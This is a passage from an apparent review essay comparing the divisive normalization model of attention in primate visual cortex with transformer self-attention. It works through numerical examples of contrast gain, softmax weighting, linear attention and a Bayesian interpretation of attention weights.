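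Reynolds and Heeger show that one model can produce both patterns, depending on the sizes of the stimulus and the attention field. If a small stimulus has a wide attention field around it, attention multiplies everything in the pool by the same gain, *g*. For a stimulus of contrast *c*, the response is proportional to

gc / (gc + σ) = c / (c + σ/g).

Attention produces pure contrast gain. It has the same effect as a smaller σ, so a given response requires less contrast, but the maximum response stays the same.

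If the stimulus is large and the attention field is narrow, the outer part of the stimulus adds suppression that attention doesn't multiply. The response is then proportional to

gc / (gc + βc + σ),

where β is the strength of the suppression from the surround. At high contrast σ hardly matters and the response levels off near g / (g + β), so attention now raises the maximum. Setting *g* to 2, β to 0.9 and σ to 1 gives these responses without and with attention:

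| Contrast | Small stimulus, wide attention field | Large stimulus, narrow attention field |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 → 0.17 (+83%) | 0.08 → 0.16 (+84%) |
| 1 | 0.50 → 0.67 (+33%) | 0.34 → 0.51 (+49%) |
| 10 | 0.91 → 0.95 (+5%) | 0.50 → 0.67 (+33%) |
| 100 | 0.990 → 0.995 (+0.5%) | 0.52 → 0.69 (+31%) |

The right-hand column resembles Williford and Maunsell's mixed result. Other sizes bring the model closer to pure response gain.

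The stimuli in the two experiments differed in the direction Reynolds and Heeger's explanation requires: Reynolds, Pasternak and Desimone used small ones, while Williford and Maunsell filled the receptive field. The difference in attention fields is more speculative. Williford and Maunsell's monkeys had to prepare an accurate eye movement to the target, which might have narrowed their attention, but nobody measured whether it did. Reynolds and Heeger also adjusted other parameters, including the neurons' baseline firing, until the model's curves looked like the data. They therefore showed that the two results could be compatible, but left it to later experiments to control the sizes of both the stimulus and the attention field.

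The shape of the attention field, A, could settle another dispute in the same way. Some experiments had found that attention scales a neuron's tuning curve (its response to each orientation) without changing the curve's width, while others had found that it narrows the curve. Attention has the first effect if A favours a location but is the same for all orientations, and the second if A favours particular features.

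The model has held up fairly well since. *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1* says normalization models have had "notable success" in explaining how attention interacts with contrast. *Differing effects of attention in single-units and populations* uses the model to explain why single neurons and whole populations can show different kinds of gain, given that neurons vary in their tuning. *hMT+ activity predicts the effect of spatial attention on surround suppression* applies it to people judging the direction of motion, with a narrow attention field in some conditions and a wide one in others. But the attention field, A, can in principle take any shape, so the model is easy to fit after the fact and is most informative when an experimenter fixes A in advance.

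### Procedure and circuit

In Marr's terms, Reynolds and Heeger's model belongs mainly to the algorithmic level, although they call it "computational" and not "mechanistic". It specifies a representation (activity across neurons that differ in preferred position and feature) and a procedure (multiply, pool and divide), but it doesn't derive that procedure from a problem the animal faces. Theorists have suggested several benefits of normalization, such as keeping firing rates within a workable range, but none of these determines how large the attentional gain A should be when a cue is right 80% of the time.

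The division could have several physical causes. In shunting inhibition, inhibitory neurons open channels in another neuron's membrane, which raises its conductance. By Ohm's law, voltage equals current divided by conductance, so any excitatory current then has a smaller effect on the voltage. Synapses that weaken with heavy use can produce nearly the same result. So can a drop in noise at high contrast, because a less noisy neuron crosses its firing threshold less often. Reynolds and Heeger leave open whether the cortex uses one of these mechanisms or a mixture.

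A circuit can also arrive at the quotient without any component that divides. Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani (2024), in *Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization*, analyse a network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. In its simplest version, an excitatory neuron with activity *y* receives an input *z* multiplied by a gain *b*, and loses activity at a rate of √a × y, where *a* is the activity of an inhibitory neuron. It stops changing when gains and losses balance, which happens when

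y = bz / √a.

The inhibitory neuron, meanwhile, settles at σ² plus the pooled value of b²z². The firing rate is y², so it ends up as

b²z² / (pooled b²z² + σ²).

This is the normalization equation, with b² in place of A and z² in place of E. If z² is 10 for both stimuli, b² is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, and σ is 1, the circuit settles at the same 0.65 and 0.32 as before. Rawat and colleagues proved that this version returns to its balance point after any small disturbance, whatever the parameters. Older circuit models only approximate division, and only for some settings. The proof shows that neuron-like parts can perform normalization stably, but not that the cortex is wired this way.

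The circuit that delivers the attention signal may differ between species. Xia and colleagues describe a mouse circuit in which signals from the frontal cortex excite one class of inhibitory neurons in visual cortex. These inhibit a second class, which allows the excitatory neurons to fire more. In monkeys, the corresponding signals appear to go mostly to excitatory neurons directly. If both circuits apply the same gain, this would be a case of multiple realization within biology, but Xia and colleagues caution that it is unclear how closely the two species' circuits correspond.

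Because the model describes a steady state, it misses much of what happens over time. Reynolds, Pasternak and Desimone found no effect of attention on the first burst of firing after a high-contrast stimulus appeared. The model also has no mechanism for the changes in variability and synchrony, and it doesn't represent whole objects, although attention to one feature of an object tends to spread to its other features.

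Xia and colleagues review two further kinds of change over time. First, even when people hold their attention on one place, their performance rises and falls with brain rhythms of 3 to 8 cycles per second, as if they were briefly sampling the alternatives. Second, small columns of cortex switch between vigorous and faint firing. Attention lengthens the vigorous phases only in columns that represent the attended location, whereas general arousal lengthens them more widely. Monkeys respond fastest when the matching columns in V1 and V4 are both in a vigorous phase, so some of the apparently steady gain in averaged data may come from how often the cortex is in that phase.

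### Where the attention field comes from

The model's most serious omission is the source of the attention field, A. Reynolds and Heeger assume that it arrives as feedback from higher cortical areas, and in simulations the modeller sets it by hand. The model therefore explains how cortex favours a target once something else has chosen it. Researchers have tried to find what chooses the target by stimulating or silencing candidate areas.

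The frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements, is the best-supported source of signals to visual cortex. Moore and Armstrong (2003), in *Selective gating of visual signals by microstimulation of frontal cortex*, stimulated this area with currents too weak to move the eyes. V4 neurons with receptive fields at the matching location responded more, and those with fields elsewhere responded less. *Top-Down Control of Visual Attention by the Prefrontal Cortex* notes that this happened only when a stimulus was present and that the effect was stronger with distractors. Both findings fit a signal that multiplies E before a competition. When there is no stimulus, E is zero and so is A × E. *Transcranial focused ultrasound remotely modulates extrastriate visual cortex* reports that ultrasound aimed at the frontal eye field also changes activity in V4.

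Visual cortex also seems to need this input for attention to have its full effect. In *Lesions of prefrontal cortex reduce attentional modulation of neuronal responses and synchrony*, Gregoriou, Rossi and colleagues (2014) removed the lateral prefrontal cortex, including the frontal eye field, from one hemisphere in two macaques and cut the main connections between the hemispheres. Attention then had less effect on firing and synchrony in V4 on the lesioned side. The lesion was much larger than the frontal eye field, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from losing that area.

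The parietal cortex may contribute more to what stands out in an image. Xia and colleagues describe an experiment in which silencing part of it made neurons in the frontal eye field respond much more weakly to an odd one out among other stimuli, while their response to a single stimulus stayed normal. The monkeys' gaze also followed conspicuous parts of natural images less closely. Such experiments are hard to interpret because other areas can compensate for the silenced one. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes a study in which silencing a parietal area on one side increased activity across the attention network in both hemispheres, most of all in the frontal eye field.

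Silencing the superior colliculus disrupts attentive behaviour but not the usual attention-related changes in visual cortex, which complicates the idea that A acts mainly in visual cortex. In *Comparing frontal eye field and superior colliculus contributions to covert spatial attention*, Bollimunta, Bogadhi and Krauzlis (2018) silenced each structure and used changes in eye movements to gauge how strongly the inactivation had worked. Silencing either one could impair attention, but the impairment from the colliculus appeared with eye-movement changes half as large. Katz, Bohlen and colleagues (2025) briefly interfered with the colliculus using light and produced deficits in covert attention at specific locations, independent of any effect on sensing or moving.

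The colliculus may act on later stages instead. In *Effects of inactivating primate superior colliculus on frontal eye field neurons*, Katz and Krauzlis recorded from the frontal eye field of two macaques before and during inactivation of the colliculus. Folkert, Katz and Krauzlis (2026) report in *Attention-related LFP power in macaque FEF and fSTS* that inactivation reduces the effects of attention on firing in both the frontal eye field and the floor of the superior temporal sulcus. *Attention-related modulation of caudate neurons depends on superior colliculus activity* found a similar dependence in the caudate, part of the basal ganglia, which help to select actions. An animal may therefore need more than a stronger signal in V4 to act on the right stimulus.

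The pulvinar, a part of the thalamus with connections throughout visual cortex, seems to coordinate visual areas. *The alpha rhythm*, a review, describes the pulvinar as driving synchrony between V4 and a later visual area when macaques attend to a target. But Zhou et al. (2016), in *Pulvinar-Cortex Interactions*, found that deactivating the pulvinar increased slow rhythms associated with inattention or sleep. They concluded that the cortex needs the pulvinar in order to stay active at all, so a loss of attention when the pulvinar is deactivated doesn't show that it directs attention.

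Some researchers have suggested that V4 itself is a source of the attention signal. *Microstimulation of visual area V4 improves visual stimulus detection* reports a 30% benefit when stimulation began at least 200 milliseconds before the target, and notes that damage to V4 causes severe attentional deficits. Yet both results would also follow if V4 only received the signal, since stimulating V4 could mimic the signal and damaging V4 would block its effect.

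*Visual attention*, a 2026 review, concludes that more than one part of the primate visual system integrates signals and directs attention. The strength of attention may also be controlled separately. *Rapid dynamics of dorsal raphe serotonin neurons*, also from 2026, links the strength of visual attention to serotonin neurons in the brainstem and models their influence as a change in normalization.

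In *Neuronal Features of Visual Attention in the Mouse Superior Colliculus*, Wang, Quaia and colleagues (2026) trained three groups of mice to treat the same visual stimuli as more or less important. Several attention-related responses in the colliculus, especially in its deeper layers, depended on what the mice had learned. A full account of A would therefore have to explain both how an animal learns what to attend to and how the signal reaches the cortex.

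## Self-attention step by step, compared with cortical gain

The normalization model describes a procedure that cortex might use to favour a target. Comparing it with a transformer at the algorithmic level requires an equally detailed description of the transformer's procedure, which began as an addition to translation software. The first version of that procedure resembles top-down attention in the brain more closely than the self-attention in today's language models does.

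### Aligning words in translation

Early neural translation systems had two parts. An encoder read the source sentence and compressed it into a single vector, and a decoder produced the translation from that vector, word by word. The vector had the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty, and long sentences came out badly. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed this bottleneck. Their encoder kept one vector for each source word, and the decoder mixed those vectors afresh for every word it produced. Each time, it went through three steps:

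1. A small network compares the decoder's current state with each source vector, h<sub>j</sub>, and gives a score, e<sub>j</sub>, for how relevant that part of the source is to the next word.
2. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one: α<sub>j</sub> = exp(e<sub>j</sub>) / (sum of exp(e) over all source words).
3. The decoder adds up the source vectors in those proportions, c = sum of α<sub>j</sub>h<sub>j</sub>, and uses the result to choose the next word.

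Every step is smooth, so training could adjust the scoring network along with the rest of the model, and nobody had to specify which English word went with which French one. The learned weights look sensible. When the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it put a strong weight on "Area" for "zone", then moved back through "Economic" and "European". For the "l'" of "l'homme", it put weight on both "the" and "man", which helps because the form of the French article depends on the next word.

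Bahdanau and colleagues called this "a mechanism of attention", and it greatly improved translation. After training on sentences of up to 50 words, a system with attention scored 26.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while one without it scored 17.8. The system with attention also did no worse on sentences of 50 words or more than on shorter ones.

Two changes led from here to the transformer. According to the review *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), Luong and colleagues simplified the scoring by replacing the small network with a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. The dot product is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. Vaswani and colleagues then dropped the surrounding recurrent networks and built the model around attention. In most of its attention layers, the vectors being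 compared came from the same sequence, which is why this is called *self*-attention.

### One head, step by step

An attention head starts with a vector for each token and multiplies it by each of three learned matrices to get a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The query represents what information would be useful to the token, the key represents what other tokens' queries can match, and the value is the content the token passes on. These descriptions are only a guide, since training sets the matrices and nobody decides what they encode.

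For a token with query q, the head computes

score of token j = q · k<sub>j</sub> / √d

weight of token j = exp(score of j) / (sum of exp(score) over all tokens)

output = sum of (weight of j) × v<sub>j</sub>

where k<sub>j</sub> and v<sub>j</sub> are the key and value of token j, and d is the number of entries in each query and key.

Suppose that a text begins "Mary said she", and that in one head the query for "she" is (2, 0, 2, 0). Here d is 4, so the head divides each dot product by 2. With some made-up keys and values, the calculation looks like this:

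| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| said | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
| she | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (5, 5) |

The output for "she" is (7.1, 2.9), which is mostly the value from "Mary".

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights. Each extra point multiplies a token's weight, relative to the others, by about 2.7. The head divides by √d to keep these differences small. Without the division, the scores would be 4, 2 and 0, and "Mary" would get 87% of the weight. Longer vectors tend to produce larger differences. If the entries of the queries and keys are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their dot products have a standard deviation of √d, which is 8 when d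 is 64. A gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight about 3,000 times the other. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such uneven weights hinder learning, because small changes to the scores then barely affect the output.

During training, the model receives the whole text at once, so it could copy the next word instead of learning to predict it. To prevent this, a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those tokens get no weight.

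A head's output is a weighted average, so it can never leave the region that the values enclose, as Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) point out in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*. In the example, no query could make the output (12, 0) or (0, 0). They also prove that no such average can compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network with several heads and layers can compute it.

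### From one head to a layer

Processing a verb might require information about both its subject and its tense, and a single weighted average would blend the two. A layer therefore runs several heads, each with its own matrices. In the original transformer, each token's vector had 512 entries and each layer had eight heads with queries, keys and values of 64 entries, so the eight small heads required about as much computation as one full-sized head. The layer joins the eight outputs end to end, multiplies them by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the token's existing vector. Because the old vector isn't replaced, "she" can keep its own content while gaining some from "Mary". A small network then processes each token separately.

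The equations for an attention head don't depend on the order of the tokens, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector to encode its position. Visual cortex doesn't need an equivalent, because each neuron's receptive field already corresponds to a location in the visual field.

### Attention in current models

Comparing every token with every other takes a lot of computation for long texts. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about a million scores per head, and a text of 100,000 tokens needs ten billion, or half that with a mask. Vaswani and colleagues suggested limiting each token to its neighbours, and some current models do this with a "sliding window" over the most recent tokens. The sliding window is a kind of sparse attention, in which a head calculates only some of the scores.

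Linear attention is a more radical change. If the weights are plain dot products, with no exponential, the head can rearrange the sum:

sum of (q · k<sub>j</sub>) v<sub>j</sub> = (sum of v<sub>j</sub>k<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup>) q

The bracket on the right is a matrix whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. The model can update it as each token arrives, without going back to earlier tokens. But this fixed-size matrix has to hold everything the model might need later, which is much the same bottleneck that Bahdanau and colleagues set out to remove.

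Many models from 2025 and 2026 are hybrids. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes several, including Qwen3.5, which follows every three linear layers with one full softmax layer, and Kimi Linear, which replaces most of its full-attention layers with linear ones. Others combine linear layers with sliding windows, which keeps memory use constant however long the text is. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) tests this arrangement with five linear layers for each window layer, and reports that linear attention becomes faster than softmax at about 8,000 tokens. The two kinds of layer may do different jobs, since *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrid language models the linear layers construct the query and the softmax layers use it to retrieve information.

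"Attention" therefore now refers to a family of procedures, and a correspondence with cortex might hold for some of them but not others. Many linear versions omit both the exponential and the division by a pooled total, which is the main feature softmax attention shares with the normalization model.

### Softmax as a form of normalization

In the normalization model, a neuron with stimulus drive E and attentional gain A has the response

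R = AE / (pooled AE + σ).

Now suppose that a softmax takes log E + log A as each neuron's score. The exponential of log E + log A is AE, so the result is

exp(log E + log A) / sum of exp(log E + log A) = AE / sum of AE.

This is the normalization equation without σ, if the pool is a simple sum. For two stimuli with drives of 10 and gains of 2 and 1, it gives 0.67 and 0.33, compared with the model's 0.65 and 0.32 when σ was 1.

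The derivation shows that adding to a score has the same effect as multiplying a drive. In the "Mary said she" example, adding log 2 (about 0.69) to the score for "said" doubles its exponential, from 2.72 to 5.44. The weight of "said" rises from 0.24 to 0.39, while the weights of "Mary" and "she" fall to 0.53 and 0.07, although their scores haven't changed. The response to an unattended stimulus falls in the same way in Reynolds and Heeger's model.

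The mask is an extreme case of gain. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida, 2025) rewrites it as multiplication by 1 for every permitted token and by 0 for every later one. In the normalization model's terms, the mask is an attention field, and like the model's attention field, A, it comes from outside the tokens.

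The constant σ also has a counterpart in some real models, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains. Adding σ to the denominator is equivalent to adding one more token with a score of log σ and a value of zero, which takes a share of the weight but adds nothing to the output. "Off-by-one" attention adds 1 to the denominator, while OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS adds a number that each head learns.

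The extra term matters most when nothing is relevant. If three tokens all have a score of −3, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33, just as it would if all three were strong matches. Adding 1 to the denominator reduces each weight to 0.04. In neurons, σ has the same effect on responses to faint stimuli. Without it, a lone stimulus would produce the same response at every contrast. Contrast gain would also disappear, because attention would multiply the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

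Transformers without such a term often give large weights to the first few tokens of a text, regardless of their meaning. Bae and colleagues cite work that attributes this partly to the requirement that weights sum to one. If so, the first tokens may act like σ by absorbing weight that no other token should get.

### How much the derivation proves

The algebra alone is weak evidence that self-attention corresponds to cortical gain, because any set of positive weights that sums to one is the softmax of its own logarithms. The comparison also has to include how each system computes the numbers it divides.

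A transformer takes the exponential of a dot product. In visual cortex, the drive seems to grow as a power of the stimulus's contrast. Reynolds and Heeger used a power of 1 to keep their simulations simple, but acknowledged that fitting recordings from neurons would require a higher power. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026), which proposes that brains approximate softmax by divisive normalization, notes that the power law and the exponential behave similarly but are not mathematically identical.

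The difference shows up when all the inputs grow by the same factor. If σ is ignored, squaring inputs of 2 and 1 and dividing each by the sum of the squares gives 0.8 and 0.2, while softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling the inputs to 4 and 2 leaves the first result unchanged, but softmax now gives 0.88 and 0.12. This happens because the power law depends only on the ratio between the inputs, which doubling preserves, while softmax depends on the difference between them. An experimenter could look for this in cortex by raising the contrast of everything in a display by the same factor, provided that the contrasts were high enough for σ not to matter.

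But transformers may not need the exponential. Gao and colleagues split softmax into two parts, a function that makes every score positive and a division by the total, and tested them separately in a language model with 124 million parameters. They found that the division was the critical part. When they replaced the exponential with softplus, log(1 + e<sup>x</sup>), which grows much more slowly, and rescaled the scores, the model did about as well as the standard one on texts of the length it had trained on. They compare the effect of the division during training to lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours, because increasing one token's weight must reduce the others.

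Their full method adds a second stage that subtracts a threshold from the weights, raises what remains to a power, and divides by the total again. This is close to the cortical formula, though they introduced it to stop the weights from becoming more uniform over long texts. With it, the model's prediction error stayed nearly constant on texts 16 times longer than those it had trained on.

Richter and Wattenhofer's results suggest that the division may not be essential. They trained more than 25,000 small models on artificial tasks, using softmax in some models and a rescaling that allows negative weights in others. The models without softmax learned under a wider range of training settings. On a task that required picking out one token from a sequence, every design could succeed with suitable settings, including one that just added up the tokens' vectors. Competition between tokens still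 seems useful for language.

### Another way to match the equations

Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, match the two procedures differently. They start from a simple gain model of spatial attention, which multiplies each neuron's response without attention by a weight, α. This weight is larger when the neuron's preferred location is closer to the attended location. They treat the attended location as the query, each neuron's preferred location as its key, and its response without attention as its value. On this basis, they call the two kinds of attention "very closely related".

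Yang and Wang match the softmax weight to the attentional gain, whereas the derivation from the normalization model matches it to the neuron's final response. These are different claims about cortex, because Reynolds and Heeger's gains are independent of one another. A can be 2 at one location and stay at 1 everywhere else, and competition comes later, from the division. If the gains came from a softmax, raising one would lower the rest before they had affected any neuron.

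Yang and Wang's version has the advantage of explaining where the gains come from, which Reynolds and Heeger leave to the modeller. It also has some physiological support from the "feature-similarity gain principle" of Treue and colleagues, which Reynolds and Heeger discuss. According to this principle, a neuron's gain depends on how well its preferences match the attended location or feature, much like comparing a query with a key. But a neuron's preferences are fairly stable, whereas a transformer computes every key from the token's current content, so the same word can have different keys in different sentences.

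### Where the procedures differ

Gain changes how strongly a neuron responds but not what it responds to. A neuron with a receptive field in the upper left still signals what is there, only more or less strongly. An attention head moves content, for example by adding some of the vector for "Mary" to the vector for "she". The same difference appears in Yang and Wang's equations, where the gain model only multiplies, while the head multiplies and then adds up the results.

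Cortex could do the adding at a later stage. A TE neuron has a receptive field that covers several objects and receives signals that originate from many V4 neurons, so attention in V4 could change the mixture that reaches it. But the normalization model has only one attention field at a time for the whole population. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a single head computes 1,000 sets of weights at once, one for each token, as if every neuron had its own attention field.

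In the normalization model, the drive E is the signal a neuron passes on and also determines how much the neuron suppresses others, so a high-contrast distractor is hard to ignore. An attention head uses separate quantities for these roles. The key affects how much weight a token gets, and the value determines what it contributes. Doubling a token's value would double its contribution without taking weight from the others.

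Self-attention also differs from cortical gain in that each token's query comes from the token itself, while A reaches visual cortex from elsewhere. Bahdanau and colleagues' system is closer to cortex in this respect. Its source sentence is like a scene, and a separate network, the decoder, determines which parts to favour. The decoder has its own task and memory of what it has produced so far. Vaswani and colleagues kept this arrangement in some layers of their translation model, where the queries came from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder. Most current language models have no separate encoder, so they have only self-attention.

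Bottom-up attention, which the scene itself attracts, may be a better match for self-attention. A lone red shape among green ones stands out because it differs from them, without any signal about the task. In *From generative AI to the brain*, the physicist Claudius Gros suggests that bottom-up attention could be a variant of self-attention with a smaller range, because how the brain detects what stands out changes only slowly in adults. In both cases the signal comes from comparing inputs with each other, but the result in the brain is still a stronger response to the red shape, not a transfer of its content to the green ones.

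The two procedures also differ in timing. A self-attention layer compares all pairs of tokens in a fixed number of consecutive steps, however long the text is. Chelazzi's recordings showed that competition in cortex takes time to resolve. *The neuroscience of transformers* (König and Negrello, 2026) proposes a mapping between transformers and cortical columns, and lists where it doesn't fit. Signals pass through a transformer's layers in one direction, but cortical columns are strongly recurrent and receive feedback from other areas throughout. The input also has a larger role in a transformer. In cortex, the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, may supply only 10–15% of the synapses on the neurons that receive its input.

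Stacking layers narrows this gap somewhat. Queries in later layers depend on information that earlier layers have combined, and a model that generates text takes each new word as input. But a later layer can't change the attention weights that an earlier layer used for the same token, whereas feedback in cortex can alter a competition that is still under way.

### The missing loop

Gros thinks the most important difference is how the two fields study attention. Neuroscientists usually study how top-down signals change activity in early sensory areas separately from how the brain generates those signals. Engineers can't separate the two, because parts of a network trained separately develop incompatible internal codes. They train the whole network together so that the parts that produce queries adapt to the parts that use the results. *From generative AI to the brain* concludes that a full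 theory of attention must include the "self-consistency loop" between generating attention signals and processing them.

This describes Reynolds and Heeger's model well, since nothing in the model can change A. It describes experiments less well, because researchers who stimulate the frontal eye field and record from V4 are studying both a source of the signal and its effect. But these experiments trace the influence only from the source to visual cortex, and a loop also requires visual cortex to influence the source.

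A small change to the normalization model shows what this could add. Suppose two stimuli produce drives of 12 and 10, and σ is 1. Without attention, the responses are 0.52 and 0.43. If each stimulus's gain then depends on the response to it, with A = 1 + 4R, updating the gains once gives responses of 0.57 and 0.42. Repeating the update until nothing changes gives 0.62 and 0.37. The loop increases the difference between the responses from 0.09 to 0.25, although no outside signal favours either stimulus. The rule for A is invented, but under any rule that ties A to the responses, the gains and responses have to satisfy both equations at once, which is what "self-consistency" means here.

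A transformer has this loop during training, which adjusts the queries according to how useful the resulting mixtures are. While processing a text, it only approximates the loop, because each layer makes one update using its own matrices. The normalization model leaves the loop out, although cortex presumably has it on both timescales.

### Which steps the two share

The normalization model and softmax attention both give each candidate a positive strength and divide it by a pooled total, so raising one candidate's strength lowers the others' shares. If the feature-similarity principle is right, both systems also set those strengths partly by matching each candidate against a description of what is being sought. They differ in where that description comes from and in what happens after the division, when an attention head moves content from one token to another.

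Both systems also use the shared division outside attention. Normalization explains effects in V1 that don't involve attention, and Reynolds and Heeger suggest that evolution adapted existing normalization circuits. The original transformer also used softmax at its output, to turn the final scores into probabilities for the next word. The shared division is therefore only modest evidence that the two systems share a procedure for *attention*. A shared matching step would be better evidence, because matching determines what each system selects, but the normalization model takes the result of matching as an input and doesn't include how cortex would compute it.

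## What problem self-attention solves

The equation for self-attention specifies what function it computes. A comparison with the brain at the computational level also requires knowing why that function is the right one, which is less clear. Engineers first used attention for translation and kept it because it worked on almost everything else, but this doesn't explain what problem it solves. It might ration a limited resource, infer which tokens are relevant, or retrieve information from memory, and each of these possibilities has a counterpart in theories of the brain.

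### Competition without savings

Softmax weights sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. But an attention head selects only after doing the work that a system with limited capacity would ration. It computes a key and a value for every token and compares every key with the query before arriving at the weights. A token with a weight of 0.001 goes through the same multiplications as one with a weight of 0.9. A token that gets little weight from the others also receives as much processing as they do. It still gets its own mixture from every head, and the small network after each attention layer processes it like any other token.

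Even choosing a single token would save little computation. In "hard" attention, a head draws one token at random, with probabilities given by the weights, and passes on only that token's value. Singh and Buckley (*Attention: Marginal Probability is All You Need?*, 2023) point out that the computation still grows with the square of the text's length, because the head must compute the weights before it can draw from them. If queries, keys and values have 64 entries, each pair of tokens takes 64 multiplications for the score and 64 for mixing the values, and hard attention would remove only those used for mixing.

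The competition is also limited to each receiving token's mixture, where the weights sum to one. A name near the start of a text can therefore have a weight of 0.9 in the mixtures of a hundred later words at once. Queries don't compete with each other. A head can process a thousand of them in parallel, and adding another doesn't change the others' weights. People, by contrast, often do worse at two tasks when they do them together than when they do each one alone.

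Sparse variants save computation. With a sliding window of 1,000 tokens, a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 100 million scores per head instead of 5 billion. But the window depends only on position, so it excludes distant tokens even when they matter. Lindsay's definition requires *flexible* control of a limited resource, which a fixed window doesn't provide. A design that first used a small amount of computation to pick promising tokens for full comparison would fit the definition much better, because relevance would determine where the computation goes.

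A standard attention head has one limited resource, the size of its output. In the original transformer, each head's output has 64 entries, however long the text is, and an equal mixture of a thousand value vectors would be hard to separate. The attention weights determine which tokens' content fills that space. If this is their purpose, heads with longer value vectors should spread their weights more widely, which engineers could test. The selection would still come after full processing, as in Deutsch and Deutsch's theory of hearing.

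### Inferring which token is the source

Singh and Buckley offer a different reason for the weights. Suppose that each token has one source among the tokens available to it, and that the network doesn't know which one. The head can then work out a probability for each candidate and average over them:

1. Before any comparison, each candidate has a prior probability of being the source. In ordinary self-attention, these are all equal.
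2. The exponential of a candidate's score measures how well it fits the token that needs a source.
3. Multiplying the prior by the fit, and dividing by the total over all candidates, gives the probability that each candidate is the source.
4. The output is the average of the candidates' values, weighted by these probabilities.

With equal priors, the third step is softmax. In the "Mary said she" example, the weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become the probabilities that each word is the source for "she", and the output is the expected value under those probabilities. Statisticians call averaging over an unknown this way "marginalizing", which explains the paper's title. In this view, soft attention calculates the average exactly, while hard attention roughly approximates it from one random draw.

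The ideal observer in the cueing task does something very similar. Its prior is 0.8 for the cued location and 0.2 for the other. If the evidence ratios are 4 and 1, and there is a target somewhere, the probability that it is at the cued location is

0.8 × 4 / (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.94.

If the ratios are reversed, it is 0.5. A softmax gives the same numbers if its scores are the logarithms of the evidence ratios and the cue adds the logarithm of the corresponding prior to each score. At this level of description, an attention head and an ideal observer could be solving the same problem.

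But they use the result differently. An observer deciding whether there was a target needs the denominator, which is 3.4 in the first case and 1.6 in the second. Softmax divides by it and then discards it, so the weights indicate where the target probably was but not whether there was one.

Different priors give different kinds of attention. A causal mask gives later tokens a prior of zero, and a sliding window does the same for distant tokens. Singh and Buckley also derive slot attention, a method for finding objects in images, by reversing the direction of the unknown link. Each image patch must then belong to one of a few slots, so the slots compete for patches, much as objects compete for a neuron in biased competition.

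Singh and Buckley extend the approach to predictive coding, a theory in which neurons pass on the errors in the brain's predictions. Earlier versions of the theory explained attention as giving some errors more weight. Their version adds a softmax across the errors that reach a neuron, so the errors compete. The proposal is mathematical, and they don't compare it with recordings.

The Bayesian account fits too easily, because it treats the scores as evidence whatever the query and key matrices contain. An untrained transformer with random matrices also computes an exact average over possible sources, but under a nonsensical model of the text. The account explains what a trained head does only if there is a fact about which token is the source and the attention weights track the probability that each token is the source. An experimenter could test this by writing texts in which one of two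 earlier tokens determines the next, varying how often each does, and checking whether any head's weights follow those proportions.

### Bayesian predictions in small transformers

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested the related claim that a transformer's *predictions* match exact Bayesian ones. The correct probabilities for natural text aren't known, so they built artificial tasks, which they call "wind tunnels", where they could calculate the probabilities exactly.

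In one task, each sequence uses a new random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The model sees pairs one at a time and has to predict the output for a new input, but it can only rule out outputs that have already appeared. After 12 pairs, eight outputs remain equally likely, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. There are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible pairings, so the model can't memorize them. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters differed from the correct uncertainty by 0.003 bits on average.

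Another task uses a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random from step to step and emits a symbol each time. Each sequence begins with the probabilities for that process. To predict well, the transformer has to keep updating its estimate of the hidden state. A transformer trained on sequences of 20 steps had an average error of 0.000075 bits in its uncertainty, which rose to only 0.029 bits on sequences of 50 steps. Different distributions can have the same uncertainty, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions, which nearly matched too.

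This is strong evidence that transformers can make Bayesian predictions, but weak evidence that attention infers sources, because the two claims concern different probabilities. In the pairing task, the outputs that have already appeared are the ones that can't be the answer, so a head's weight on an earlier output can't be the probability that it is the answer. A good strategy would use every earlier output to rule out an answer, and there is no single source to infer.

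Agarwal and colleagues also prove that, given unlimited data and capacity, a network of any architecture, with or without attention, scores best on the usual training objective by predicting exactly as Bayes' rule would. An LSTM, an older recurrent network without attention, came within 0.009 bits on the pairing task.

The researchers trained simple readouts to estimate the correct uncertainty from the transformer's activity before each component, then applied them to the activity after it. The estimates improved most across the per-token networks, which suggests that these networks do most of the arithmetic, while attention brings together the information they need. Attention was still essential. When the researchers disabled it in the top two layers of a model for the hidden-state task, the error was only 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but reached 1.79 bits at 50.

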